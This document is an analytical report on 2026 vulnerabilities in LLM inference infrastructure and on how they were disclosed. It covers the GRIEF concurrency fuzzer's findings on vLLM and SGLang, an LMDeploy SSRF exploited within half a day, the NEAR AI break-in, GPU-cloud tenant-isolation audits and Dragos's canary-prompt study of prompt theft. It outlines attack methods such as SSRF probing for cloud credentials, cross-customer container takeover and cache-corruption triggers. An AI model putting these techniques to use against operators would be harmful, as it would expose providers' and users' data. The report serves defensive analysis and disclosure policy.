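SGLang's developers had started replacing pickle with a safer format by July, and they confirmed some of the flaws that University of Maryland researchers found. But operators could not count on getting a patch before a flaw became public. CERT/CC was probably right to publish without waiting for one, because operators could block outside access to the vulnerable parts the same day, and nobody could say when a patch would come.

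### GRIEF: testing many requests at once

The Maryland researchers built GRIEF to find bugs that appear only when several users' requests overlap. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates many unusual inputs and then tries variations of the ones that cause trouble. GRIEF sends only valid requests and varies their combination and timing, whereas a conventional fuzzer might scramble the contents of a single file or request.

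In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call each test input a trace, meaning a timetable of requests, cancellations and disconnections. GRIEF changes a trace by adding or removing events, shifting them in time, or joining parts of two traces. For example, it might fill the engine's memory with stored results from one group of requests just before a second group arrives in a burst. It monitors response times and memory use and keeps the traces that put the engine under unusual strain.

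A wrong answer is harder to recognise than a crash, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt without any bug. GRIEF therefore replays the suspicious request under controlled conditions, with the model set to choose the likeliest token each time, and finds the first token where the two answers differ. Suppose the original answer had token *a* there and the replay has token *b*. GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless if *a* was among the replay's top candidates and

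log *p*(*b*) − log *p*(*a*) < *ε*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token in the replay and *ε* is a small tolerance. If the replay gave *b* 41% and *a* 40%, a tiny rounding difference could have tipped the choice, and the left-hand side is only about 0.02. If it gave *b* 90% and *a* 0.1%, the left-hand side is about 6.8. Rounding could hardly explain that, so something in the engine probably interfered with the original answer.

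### Corrupted answers and frozen servers

The team ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a very small model to speed up the tests. The May 2026 paper reports 15 flaws. The engines' developers had confirmed 10 of them, and two had CVEs. Brachfeld reported that by July there were 16 flaws and four CVEs, while the number confirmed was still 10.

A table in the paper breaks down only 13 of the flaws. Seven affected stored results or the isolation between requests, and developers confirmed all seven. Four slowed or froze other users' requests (two confirmed), and two crashed or hung the engine (one confirmed).

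The most worrying flaws involve the KV cache, the engine's store of reusable intermediate results. If the engine reuses the wrong results, one user's request can change another user's answer. Zhao and colleagues tested one such bug on school-level maths problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request and ten times alongside a request that triggered the bug.

In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 when it ran alone. When the attacker's request ran at the same time, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The wrong answers were as fluent as the correct one, and neither the user nor the operator would have seen an error message.

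Another example is weaker. The model worked out the right answer, 20, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space, and the grading program picked up an unrelated 40 from the unfinished text. The bug still disturbed the model, though a person reading the answer might not have been misled. The team's main evaluation also does not give the share of problems that the attack corrupted, so it is hard to tell how often a real user would be affected.

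More seriously, Brachfeld reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another's session. The paper's experiments do not show this. When the researchers replaced the attacker's prompt with two unrelated texts, the victim's corrupted answer stayed exactly the same each time. It should have changed if the bug had copied the attacker's text into it. Zhao and colleagues say the bug does not seem to behave like direct text leakage. They tested only this one bug in such detail, though, so one of the others may well have leaked prompts. Whether one did matters because a provider may have to tell customers about a leaked prompt but might treat a wrong answer as an ordinary fault.

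The evidence for freezes is much stronger. On a vLLM server with eight ordinary clients, the median wait for the first token was 12.1 milliseconds. The researchers then had one attacker repeatedly send a single valid request, waiting for each to finish before sending the next. Over 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received even a first token, and their median wait was 18.8 seconds. The server stayed up and reported no errors, and it recovered as soon as the attacker stopped.

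A third bug crashed SGLang when ordinary requests for a model arrived together with requests for customised versions of it. GRIEF found the bug in about two minutes, and replaying the request trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

The researchers ran all of these tests on their own servers. Commercial providers may run modified engines or limit how quickly customers can send requests, so the results do not show that any particular service was vulnerable. The team was right not to test services used by paying customers without permission, but this leaves providers to check whether their own services are vulnerable.

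### Can anyone else check the results?

Zhao and colleagues withhold the exact trigger for the corrupted answers, the settings of the request that froze vLLM, links to the bug reports and the traces needed to repeat the attacks. They promise to release these only once disclosure is complete and "where release is appropriate", but give no date. The GPUThor team, by contrast, named a day for releasing its code.

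Outsiders can still check some of the claims. The ten confirmations came from developers who had reproduced the flaws, which is better evidence than the researchers' word alone. The paper lists the engine versions tested and identifies one of the CVEs. The team gave reviewers a copy of GRIEF and says it will release the tool publicly. Other researchers could then check whether it finds similar bugs in the same versions.

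The remaining six flaws are harder to assess. Developers may have rejected them or not looked at them yet. An outsider who runs GRIEF and finds nothing won't know whether the original claim was wrong or the search took a different path, because the tool's results depend partly on its starting traces and on chance.

Releasing the tool also weakens the case for withholding the traces. If GRIEF can find a crash in two minutes, an attacker with one rented GPU may be able to find it again without the researchers' trace. Withholding the trace for the corrupted answers probably delays attackers longer, since they would have to recognise a subtle change in otherwise normal text, but GRIEF automates much of that work too.

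The redaction is also uneven. The paper leaves out the settings for the vLLM freeze, but an appendix describes the conditions for the SGLang crash in detail, including sizes and timings. A public entry in GitLab's advisory database appears to describe the same crash and says an exploit is public. If it is the same crash, withholding the recording of it protects hardly anyone.

A better plan would be to set a release date for each flaw, perhaps 90 days after the first fixed version, so that operators have time to patch. For flaws that developers have not confirmed, the researchers could give the traces to an independent team that agrees to keep them private, which would give readers a second opinion.

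### LMDeploy: an attack within half a day

LMDeploy, an engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can serve models that accept images. Users can send an image's web address instead of the image itself, and the server fetches it. Before version 0.12.3, the server did not check whether the address was inside the operator's own network. An attacker could therefore make the server contact internal systems that outsiders could not reach, a technique called server-side request forgery.

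The times below are in UTC and come from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). Sysdig is a cloud security company that runs honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract and record attacks.

- 18 April, 15:09: an advisory appeared on LMDeploy's own project page on GitHub.
- 20 April, 21:16: the flaw entered the US National Vulnerability Database.
- 21 April, 15:04: GitHub published the advisory in its main database.
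- 22 April, 03:35: an attacker tried the flaw on one of Sysdig's decoys.

Sysdig counts from when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main listing, which gives 12 hours and 31 minutes. The Hacker News (2026) described the same interval as less than 13 hours after public disclosure, but the advisory had already been public on the project's own page for about three and a half days. Sysdig leaves out this earlier publication because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search, and people have to watch each project separately.

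The figure measures the time until one attacker reached one decoy. It is a fair measure of how long an operator had if it relied on the main database. It is a weaker measure of how fast the attacker worked, because somebody watching LMDeploy's page could have started on the 18th. But Sysdig set up the decoy only after the advisory came out, so it could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

The advisory named the faulty file and the part of the request that an attacker could misuse, explained the missing check and included a sample of the vulnerable code. Sysdig found no public proof of concept at the time and concluded that the advisory contained enough detail to build an attack from scratch. Sysdig also argues that an advisory this specific is practically a ready-made prompt for an AI model to write an exploit. That is plausible, although Sysdig has no direct evidence that this attacker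 used AI.

The attack lasted eight minutes. The attacker first tried to make the decoy fetch the credentials that a cloud provider gives its machines, which on a real server might have given access to the operator's stored models and training data. They then looked for databases and administration pages, and checked whether the server could contact an outside system they controlled. They also tried an unprotected command that can cut the link between parts of an LMDeploy cluster. The incident is evidence of how quickly attackers try new flaws, but not of damage, since Sysdig reports no attack on a real operator.

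Operators needed to know which versions were affected, that the danger came from image addresses, and that they could block those addresses or turn off image models if they could not upgrade. They did not need the advisory's sample code. Leaving it out might have gained some operators only a few hours, because a skilled attacker (or an AI model) could have worked out the missing check from the public patch. It would still have been worth leaving out, because defenders would have lost almost nothing.

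Sysdig was just as open, publishing the attacker's requests on the day of the attack, including the addresses the attacker tried. Defenders can use these requests to search their own logs, but anyone else could copy them. Since Sysdig had just argued that a detailed advisory works as an exploit, it could have given the requests to operators who asked for them and published only the general pattern for a week or two. It also sells software that detects such attacks, so it has some interest in presenting a dramatic timeline.

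Warning hosting companies before publishing the advisory would probably have helped more than shortening its text. An operator that tests each new version before installing it needs more than half a day to patch. Attacks this fast are one argument for the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic adopted in November. A few days' private notice, such as vLLM offers, would have let the largest hosts patch first, but it would not have helped a university running its own copy.

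A later flaw in LMDeploy got past the new address check. George Chen reported it privately through GitHub on 12 June and received no answer. According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764*, the flaw became public on 18 July, and a fix appeared in the main code two days later, though not yet in a released version. The maintainers could evidently write a fix quickly once they paid attention, so the 36 days of private waiting seem to have protected nobody. vLLM's process tries to keep the gap between a public fix and a release that users can install short.

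### NEAR AI: a missing password

NEAR AI sells what it calls confidential inference. It runs models in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the hardware that is supposed to keep prompts private even from NEAR AI itself. The hardware also produces a certificate showing which software is running there, so outsiders can confirm that it matches the published code, though that code may still have flaws.

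In early November 2026, an attacker ran their own code on one of NEAR AI's SGLang servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), dated 9 November, the attacker could have watched requests on that server on 8 November, including confidential ones. The attacker then moved to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older service outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Logs exposed two customers' access keys.

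NEAR AI published a prompt and fairly detailed account of the break-in, but blamed it only on a vulnerability in SGLang. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains the attack more fully and links to NEAR AI's public configuration files. Miller, a volunteer auditor of private inference systems, dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November and describes three separate faults.

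SGLang loads new model weights through a control route, an address on the server that accepts administrative commands. This route can turn the data it receives into running code, so operators are supposed to protect it with an administrator password. NEAR AI never set one and relied on its own proxy, a program that passes outside requests to the engine, to keep strangers away from the control routes. A bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

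| Fault | Who could repair it | Publicly known before the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A control route could run code from the data it received | SGLang's developers; operators could block the route | Partly. CERT/CC had warned in July of a similar route |
| The control routes had no password | NEAR AI | Yes, from August |
| The proxy let an outside request through | NEAR AI | No known report |

SGLang is partly to blame. A route that can run code should require a password by default, since some operators will forget to set one. vLLM takes a similar approach to its internal connections. According to its security guide, these are insecure by design in the underlying software, and operators should block them with a firewall. This may be reasonable for a research cluster that only its owners can reach, but it leaves a commercial provider with more to configure correctly.

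Still, the missing password was NEAR AI's mistake, and setting one would probably have stopped this attack even with the other two faults in place. The incident report mentions neither the password nor the proxy, so readers could easily conclude that a flaw in someone else's software had defeated otherwise sound precautions.

NEAR AI said it had fixed its own servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. But The Hacker News pointed out in *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) that NEAR AI did not give a CVE number, list the affected versions or say whether SGLang had released a fix. These omissions matter to other SGLang operators. NEAR AI may have been holding back details to protect them, but it could still have told them to set the administrator password and block outside access to the control routes. This would have helped attackers very little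 because CERT/CC had published similar advice in July.

NEAR AI contacted the people whose account details or agents it had confirmed were accessed, and said no one else needed to do anything. According to The Hacker News, it did not say whether it had contacted customers whose prompts passed through the server on 8 November. The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI for some chats with its Leo assistant, and NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any of them. Customers who buy confidential inference would presumably want to know that their prompts had been readable, even if nobody can prove that the attacker read them.

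### Why did three months of public warnings change nothing?

The missing password was public knowledge before the attack. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had been publishing reviews of NEAR AI's software since July. Its reviews noted in August that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. After the attack, teemoon wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps the attacker used, according to Miller.

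One possible explanation is that nobody at NEAR AI read the reviews. Miller does not say whether teemoon sent its findings to the company or only published them. Posting a file in a public repository sets no deadline and makes nobody responsible for replying. A private report to a security contact would have required somebody to decide whether to act.

NEAR AI may also have known about the problem and considered it minor. In September the proxy seemed to block outsiders, and the reviewers had not noticed that one of the control routes could run code, so a missing password on an internal route would have looked like one small item among dozens of reviews. People often underestimate flaws this way, by judging each weakness as if the other protections will hold. But a password is easy to add, and it could still protect the route if the proxy failed.

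The reviewers also had limited resources. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying NEAR AI's system, in 2025, and of no bug bounty that covers a private inference provider. Volunteers do much of the checking, and four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in the encryption used by Venice, a company that resells confidential inference. Open code makes such reviews possible, but someone still has to be responsible for finishing them and following up.

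Publishing the warning could have made the attack easier, because teemoon's reviews saved readers the work of finding the missing password. But there is no evidence that the attacker read them, and a careful attacker could have found the missing password alone, since NEAR AI's configuration files were already public. The reviews also let customers learn afterwards that the exposure had been on record for about three months, which they would not have learned from NEAR AI's report.

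The best course in August would have been to report the finding privately to NEAR AI with a short deadline, perhaps two weeks. NEAR AI could have set the password on all its servers without waiting for SGLang, and customers would not have had to install anything. If the company had not replied, teemoon could have published the finding and directly told resellers and large customers such as Brave, who could have pressed NEAR AI to fix it.

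## Security tests of GPU clouds: unnamed providers and a public audit tool

NEAR AI's missing password put its own users at risk, but a similar mistake at a GPU cloud can expose every company that rents machines there, including inference providers and their users. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, looked for such mistakes in 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published on 30 August, describes what the firm found. SemiAnalysis warned the providers privately, did not name those with the worst faults, and released a free tool that checks a rented machine for outdated software.

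### Who agreed to the tests

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters (groups of linked GPU servers) from 25 providers for the third edition of its ClusterMAX rating. The testers began with basic checks for old software, as in earlier editions, then ran full security audits for free. They looked for flaws and configuration mistakes that were already public knowledge, some for more than three years.

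The providers supplied the clusters, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* invites GPU clouds to get in touch if they want to take part. Nanos and colleagues describe their work as authorised. They don't say whether the providers had agreed in advance to a full audit, and they don't mention consent from the other customers whose information they came across.

If a GPU cloud has not invited researchers to test it, they need some other form of permission. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* reports that the security company Lava, while studying the small computers that manage servers, confirmed a password-cracking method on two systems at a GPU provider whose published policy allowed testing. Together is the only neocloud (a newer, specialist GPU cloud) that Nanos and colleagues know of that pays for reports of flaws,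 but Hyperstack also offers rewards.

The 25 providers are not a random sample. Companies that volunteer for a rating probably expect to do reasonably well, so the rest of the market may be worse. But one provider blamed a missing network key on the rush to get machines ready for SemiAnalysis, so some test clusters may have been less secure than the ones paying customers use.

### What one customer could see of another

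Nanos and colleagues give no figure to support the "most" in their title. They describe many kinds of failure but do not say how many of the 25 providers had each one, so a reader cannot work out how often customer isolation failed. Their individual cases are much better evidence than the general claim in the title.

The worst problems involved Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across many machines. One provider used a product called vCluster to give each customer what looked like a separate Kubernetes system, but ran different customers' containers on the same machines. The other software there was at least two years out of date. Network rules did not block traffic between customers by default, and anyone on the internet could reach the program that controls the containers on each machine. The testers saw three possible ways to take over another customer's containers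 and got one working in an afternoon.

The cloud provider gave SemiAnalysis a second account for the demonstration, so SemiAnalysis was both attacker and victim. The same machines also served real customers, including a prominent inference provider that sells answers from open models through OpenRouter. An intruder could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. A changed answer can do serious damage if it goes to a coding agent that runs commands without approval.

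Nanos and colleagues also write in a summary of their findings that they were able to read data across customers on public inference services. Their detailed account describes only an attack between their own two accounts. It shows that other customers' prompts could have been read, but not that anyone read them.

At another provider, the monitoring dashboard showed the testers someone else's machine alongside their own four. They reported this, kept looking, and found that the dashboard's access key could be used to read every customer's records. The customers included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. The records contained metadata such as storage use, GPU utilization, the number of requests an inference engine had handled, and project names, which an intelligence agency might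 well consider secret.

The testers had good reason to try the key, since the faulty dashboard was only a symptom of an underlying fault. They had less reason to look through the data it unlocked, because a second account, like the one in the vCluster test, would have proved the same fault without revealing the records of customers who had not consented.

The testers were more restrained with InfiniBand, a fast type of network that links GPU servers and uses partition keys to control which machines can communicate. One provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default one switched on, so they could list 532 machines and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers. They stopped there and told the provider what to change. On another cluster, the testers could see 80 machines, but a basic connection test between their own four servers failed.

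Several providers also ran old software. There, the testers escaped from a container with NVIDIAScape, a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that Wiz had published at least eight months earlier, in July 2025. These providers ran each container inside a virtual machine, which still separated the testers from the physical server. The testers did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

### Ninety days, and a call to the investors

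SemiAnalysis gave each provider 90 days and explained how to reproduce, repair and recheck every fault. No provider missed the deadline. The provider with the intelligence agency's records fixed its fault within a week, and the testers confirmed the repair. The vCluster provider needed several reminders over a few months. Nanos and colleagues give no repair times for most of the others, and in some cases they relied on the provider's written assurance that it had installed the fix.

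Providers had a strong reason to cooperate. If a provider was slow, silent or hostile, SemiAnalysis told the provider's current and prospective customers and investors about the faults. In the opinion of Nanos and colleagues, this ended well every time.

Telling current customers is easy to defend, because they can move their data or demand a repair. Investors can pressure a company's management, but they cannot protect anyone's prompts, and telling them increases the risk of a leak. The policy could also have the odd result that customers find out about exposed data only when their provider is slow to act.

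SemiAnalysis also advises GPU clouds to join Nvidia's advance-notice programme. *Fluidstack*, an earlier ClusterMAX review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, criticised the provider of that name for not belonging to any such programme. Fluidstack's clusters were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape, although it patched one within minutes of hearing from the testers and another in under an hour.

Two weeks' early notice of a flaw would do little for some of the providers in the 2026 tests, because they were running software with flaws that had been public for months or years. Only a few had an automated way to follow security bulletins, and most patched on a fixed schedule, monthly or slower.

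### What a version check finds

Anyone who rents a GPU machine can run the free tool with the command "cmax audit security". It detects the type of system, reads the versions of the installed software and compares them with a list of minimum safe versions. SemiAnalysis updates this list daily from public security bulletins. For any software that is too old, the tool shows the relevant bulletin and the version to install.

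At one provider, for example, the audit found version 29.1.3 of Docker, a widely used program for running containers. Version 29.5.1 had fixed a serious flaw that might let a malicious container run code with full control of the host.

The tool also has a live test for NVIDIAScape. It launches a container that holds a harmless file. If the toolkit is vulnerable, it runs that file on the host before the container starts, and the file leaves a mark that the test checks for. This is better evidence than a version number. But if the test succeeds, the customer's code briefly runs with full privileges on the provider's host, so a customer would be wise to ask the provider first.

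A check of version numbers would have missed most of the faults described above.

| Fault | Would a version check find it? | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated Docker or Nvidia Container Toolkit | Yes | The version number, or a live test |
| Different customers' containers on the same machines | No | Knowing how the provider divides its machines |
| A monitoring key that opens everybody's records | No | Trying the key against a second test account |
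| Default InfiniBand partition left on | No | Listing the machines visible from a rented server |
| Customer can reach the computer inside the network card | No | Looking for the link from inside the server |

The last row concerns Nvidia's BlueField cards, which contain a small computer that often keeps customers' networks separate. By default, whoever administers the server can access that computer. Nanos and colleagues point out that in a GPU cloud the administrator is often the customer, whose network access the card is supposed to restrict. They found this access open on at least one server. An intruder's changes to the card could also remain after the provider wipes the server for its next customer.

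vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) blames the provider for sharing machines against its documentation. vCluster has an obvious interest in saying so, but Nanos and colleagues agree. The audit tool would have flagged the old software on those machines. If the provider had only updated it, the next audit could have come out clean with customers still sharing machines. The actual repair involved both a newer version and the recommended design.

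A version check can also be wrong about the software it does cover. An operator that copied a fix into an older version, or switched off the faulty feature, could fail the check and still be safe. It is more dangerous for a vulnerable operator to pass, which Nvidia's incomplete toolkit patch of September 2024 would have allowed.

The tool could also help attackers, who could rent one GPU for an hour, run the audit and learn which known exploit to try. But the list of versions comes from bulletins that attackers can already read, and the NVIDIAScape exploit had been public for more than a year. Customers gain more, because many of them would otherwise have to trust what the provider says about its security. A live test for a flaw with no public exploit would be much harder to justify in the first weeks after a patch.

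### Lava's scans and Voltage Park's customers

Lava's other 2026 study began by looking for servers that exposed DCGM Exporter, the Nvidia monitoring tool mentioned earlier, to the internet. Lava did this from outside, without renting machines. The dates come from Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026).

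- March to May 2026: Lava ran four scans.
- 19 May: Nvidia reserved the CVE number, so it had probably received Lava's report by then.
- 28 July: Nvidia published its bulletin and the CVE.
- 9 October: Help Net Security covered Lava's findings, 73 days after the bulletin.

More than 2,000 exposed servers, with over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations, let anyone see what hardware they had and how busy it was. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging pages that contained the crash bug. A flood of requests to those pages might also slow down AI work on the same machine.

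Lava first assumed that careless operators had left the debugging pages open, but its researchers then saw the same behaviour in Nvidia's official, unmodified package. Nvidia could therefore fix the flaw behind what had looked like hundreds of separate mistakes, and current versions leave the pages off unless an operator turns them on. Updating does not take the tool off the internet, so an operator with the newest version could pass a version check and still expose information about its hardware to the public.

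Somebody therefore had to find the operators, but an internet address usually identifies the cloud company that owns it and reveals little about which customer is using it. The largest group of exposed machines was at Voltage Park, a GPU cloud, with 71 servers running DCGM Exporter and 672 running Node Exporter, a similar tool that reports on the rest of the server. Voltage Park confirmed that customers had installed all of the DCGM Exporters and most of the Node Exporters. Its security team then contacted the affected customers.

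A cloud provider can usefully do this even when it has nothing of its own to patch, because it knows whose machine is at which address. Blocking the connections without warning might have cut off customers who relied on them for monitoring, so asking first was sensible. A provider could avoid much of the trouble by keeping such tools off the public internet unless a customer chooses otherwise. Yakir Kadkoda of Lava told Cybernews that customers often don't know what they are inheriting or exposing.

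Voltage Park's 71 servers made up less than 4% of those exposing DCGM Exporter. Help Net Security also names Lambda, Northern Data and DigitalOcean as hosts of exposed machines but does not report whether they contacted anyone.

### Does anonymity win cooperation?

A GPU cloud provider that expects public embarrassment has little reason to lend its machines to testers. It might refuse, or prepare an unusually well-configured cluster for them, and then nobody would find the faults that affect its real customers. This is a reasonable argument for not naming providers, and Dragos also left inference providers unnamed in its planted-credential study.

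SemiAnalysis's own record does not support very well the idea that providers need anonymity to cooperate. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, April 2026) named FPT Smart Cloud and Radiant/Ori for InfiniBand faults that exposed every other endpoint on the network. Twenty-five providers took part in testing for the next edition, which was under way that month and continued until July. Fluidstack patched within minutes without any promise of anonymity, and Voltage Park helped its customers although reports named it.

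One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften its sentence about visible endpoints, saying it could hurt the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected a date. The provider's engineers had already repaired the keys by the end of 2025, months before SemiAnalysis published the sentence, so naming the company did not prevent the repair.

Providers may cooperate mainly because they want a good rating. In September 2026, CoreWeave issued a press release announcing its third top rating in a row. It is hard to tell how much anonymity added to providers' willingness to cooperate, because they could also gain a good rating and might face a call to their investors.

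### Choosing a provider without the names

By the time SemiAnalysis published, the providers had fixed the faults or said they had. Naming them in August would have shown customers which companies had let their software fall two years behind, but not where their data was currently exposed. Such a delay seems a fair guide to how promptly a company will install the next patch. Naming the providers would also have prompted existing customers to ask whether anyone other than SemiAnalysis had been looking at their data.

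The ratings only partly make up for this. On 23 September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rated 77 providers by name, commented on each, and gave medals to 19. Security affects the ratings. In April, for example, faulty network keys had kept FPT out of the silver tier. But security is one of ten criteria, which also include price and availability (SemiAnalysis, *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*). Azure held a gold rating in August when Nanos and colleagues named it as failing their minimum requirement for the Nvidia driver. Large companies with an outdated driver were named, but the provider that exposed an intelligence agency was not.

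There may be a good reason to withhold the provider's name in that case, since it would point spies towards the agency's machines. SemiAnalysis could have named each of the other providers once it had confirmed the repair, and given the dates of the report and the fix. Companies that acted quickly would then have got some credit. A provider that had only promised a fix could have stayed anonymous until somebody checked that the fix was in place.

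Naming the providers might not change much while GPUs are scarce. In the October interview *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, Kantrowitz reported Nanos's view that GPU providers can build successful businesses without particularly good service. Customers who cannot get machines elsewhere may stay with their provider. They could still keep their most sensitive work off shared servers, or insist on renting whole machines, as the leading AI labs do.

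SemiAnalysis also has a financial interest in the findings. It sells data on GPU clouds and advertises for consultants to carry out technical due diligence, the checks that buyers and investors make before a deal. Alarming findings make this research more attractive, and the investors it warns about a slow provider might buy it. Nanos and colleagues complain that the loudest commentators on AI and cybersecurity all have something to sell. This doesn't make the faults less real, and the audit tool and the main findings are free. But SemiAnalysis could have published how many of the 25 providers failed each test without naming any, which would have let readers judge whether "most" was true.

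## Dragos's planted credentials: finding leaks at unnamed inference providers

While SemiAnalysis looked for faults that would let one customer read another's data, Dragos, a security company specialising in industrial systems, looked for signs that somebody was already reading it. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent AI services nearly two million prompts, each with a unique secret hidden in it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reported break-ins at three inference providers, theft of prompts, and leaks of requests that customers had marked for zero data retention.

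With GPUThor, secrecy could stop attackers from learning a new method. The attackers in this case already had a method and the data, and their victims did not know they needed to change their passwords.

### One secret per prompt

Security researchers call a planted secret a canary token. Dragos used AWS keys, passwords for logging in to remote machines, private web links and the names of code repositories. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describe the method, which has four steps:

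1. The team creates a secret that exists nowhere else. The AWS keys really worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged everything anyone did there.
2. It puts the secret in one prompt and sends that prompt once, to one provider. It records the model, the router and the privacy setting.
3. It waits for somebody to try the key or open the link.
4. It looks up the secret to find out which prompt it came from.

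Planting keys to study thieves is an old technique. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes how the security firm Permiso left an AWS key on GitHub to see what thieves would do with it. Somebody took it within minutes and used it over two days for more than 75,000 requests to AI models, nearly all for sexual role-play. Anyone could have found Permiso's key, but Dragos's keys were in prompts that only the companies handling them should have been able to see.

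The team also had to identify those companies. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's own servers, so any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time of the fetch. Some requests also contained small errors. When a provider rejects a faulty request, each router that passes the error message back wraps it in its own error message, which exposes the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

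### What a used key proves

Nobody could guess one of these keys, so anyone who uses one must have seen the prompt, a copy of it, or Dragos's own list of secrets. The key does not show where they saw it, because a prompt may pass through a router, a reseller and a hosting company, and any of them may keep logs that others can read.

Comparing many prompts helps locate the leak. If one router forwards keys to ten providers and thieves use only the keys that went to one of them, the leak is unlikely to be at the router or at Dragos. The team made a similar comparison with models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab. Somebody opened the planted links when requests went to MiniMax's own cloud, but not when other companies ran the same models themselves, according to *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

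An opened link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a used key. Security software sometimes opens links to check for malware, and a provider has to fetch an image to answer a question about it. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when someone takes an AWS key from a stranger's prompt and tries to create user accounts with it.

If nobody uses the planted secrets, that proves less still. Suppose a thief copies *n* of them and tries each with probability *u*. The chance that the test misses the theft is

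(1 − *u*)ⁿ.

If a thief has a 1% chance of trying each stolen secret, the test misses the theft 37% of the time when 100 secrets are stolen and less than 1% of the time when 500 are, which is a good reason for Dragos to send so many prompts. But no number of prompts will detect a thief who wants business plans and never tries the passwords.

### Break-ins, nosy resellers and opened links

The earliest break-in dates from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys from one provider during a few short periods in late October. They stole every request that Dragos sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, though nobody has confirmed this. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* points out that real customers' requests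 went through the same systems and that attackers almost certainly copied those too.

The thieves tried some keys within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to create accounts that would let them back in later, and tried to switch on the AI models that AWS hosts. The Permiso case suggests one motive for switching on the models, since stolen access to them is easy to resell. One attacker had apparently broken into two of the providers at once, because secrets sent to both turned up on the same rented server at nearly the same time.

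Other people read prompts without breaking into any system. On an open marketplace for inference, some resellers offered the lowest prices, switched on ordinary request logging and collected whatever customers sent. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand from a home internet connection. Customers could end up at this marketplace without choosing it, because one router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

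MiniMax's case is harder to judge. Its systems fetched the private links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models between July and October, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax said on 24 November that a security system had stored links from messages and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had since deleted the links and had found no evidence that conversations reached third parties.

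This explanation fits much of the evidence, but storing the links at all went against the privacy setting. A private link often works like a password, since anyone who has it can open the document. The links were also typically opened two to three days after the prompt, too late to protect anyone in the original conversation.

One link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so somebody must have found the rest in stored data. KBY Technologies infers that the full prompt was stored, but a stored copy of the link would have been enough. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's report.

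MiniMax's statement did not explain the Feishu chat or mention attempts to download private code repositories named in the prompts. Dragos noticed those attempts after the link-fetching seemed to stop on 22 October. It is unclear who made them.

### Why the privacy setting did not help

OpenRouter defines zero data retention as not routinely storing prompts or answers after processing, with an exception for suspected child abuse material. When a customer turns the setting on, OpenRouter sends the request only to services that promise this in their policies, but the setting cannot enforce those promises. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, highlights a clause in which OpenRouter disclaims responsibility for how model providers handle users' inputs.

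An attacker can copy a prompt as it arrives, even if the provider keeps its promise not to retain it. That seems to be why attackers could steal zero-retention requests at two of the three providers. Moore, quoted by Cybernews, says "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", so the promise can also fail when a provider passes the request to another company.

### Who knew, and when?

None of the three hosting providers knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them, according to KBY Technologies. It is unclear when it told each one. Some of the surrounding dates are public:

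- Mid-July: the earliest break-in.
- 22 October: MiniMax's link-fetching seems to stop.
- Late October: attackers steal a couple of hundred AWS keys from one provider.
- 1 November: an attacker uses ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, to check that stolen keys still work.
- 11 November: the last day on which OpenRouter sends traffic to Phala, an inference provider, according to Miller. Another provider, Novita, stops sending requests to MiniMax by mistake.
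- 19 November: Dragos publishes its findings without naming the companies.
- 22 November: OpenRouter announces its response.
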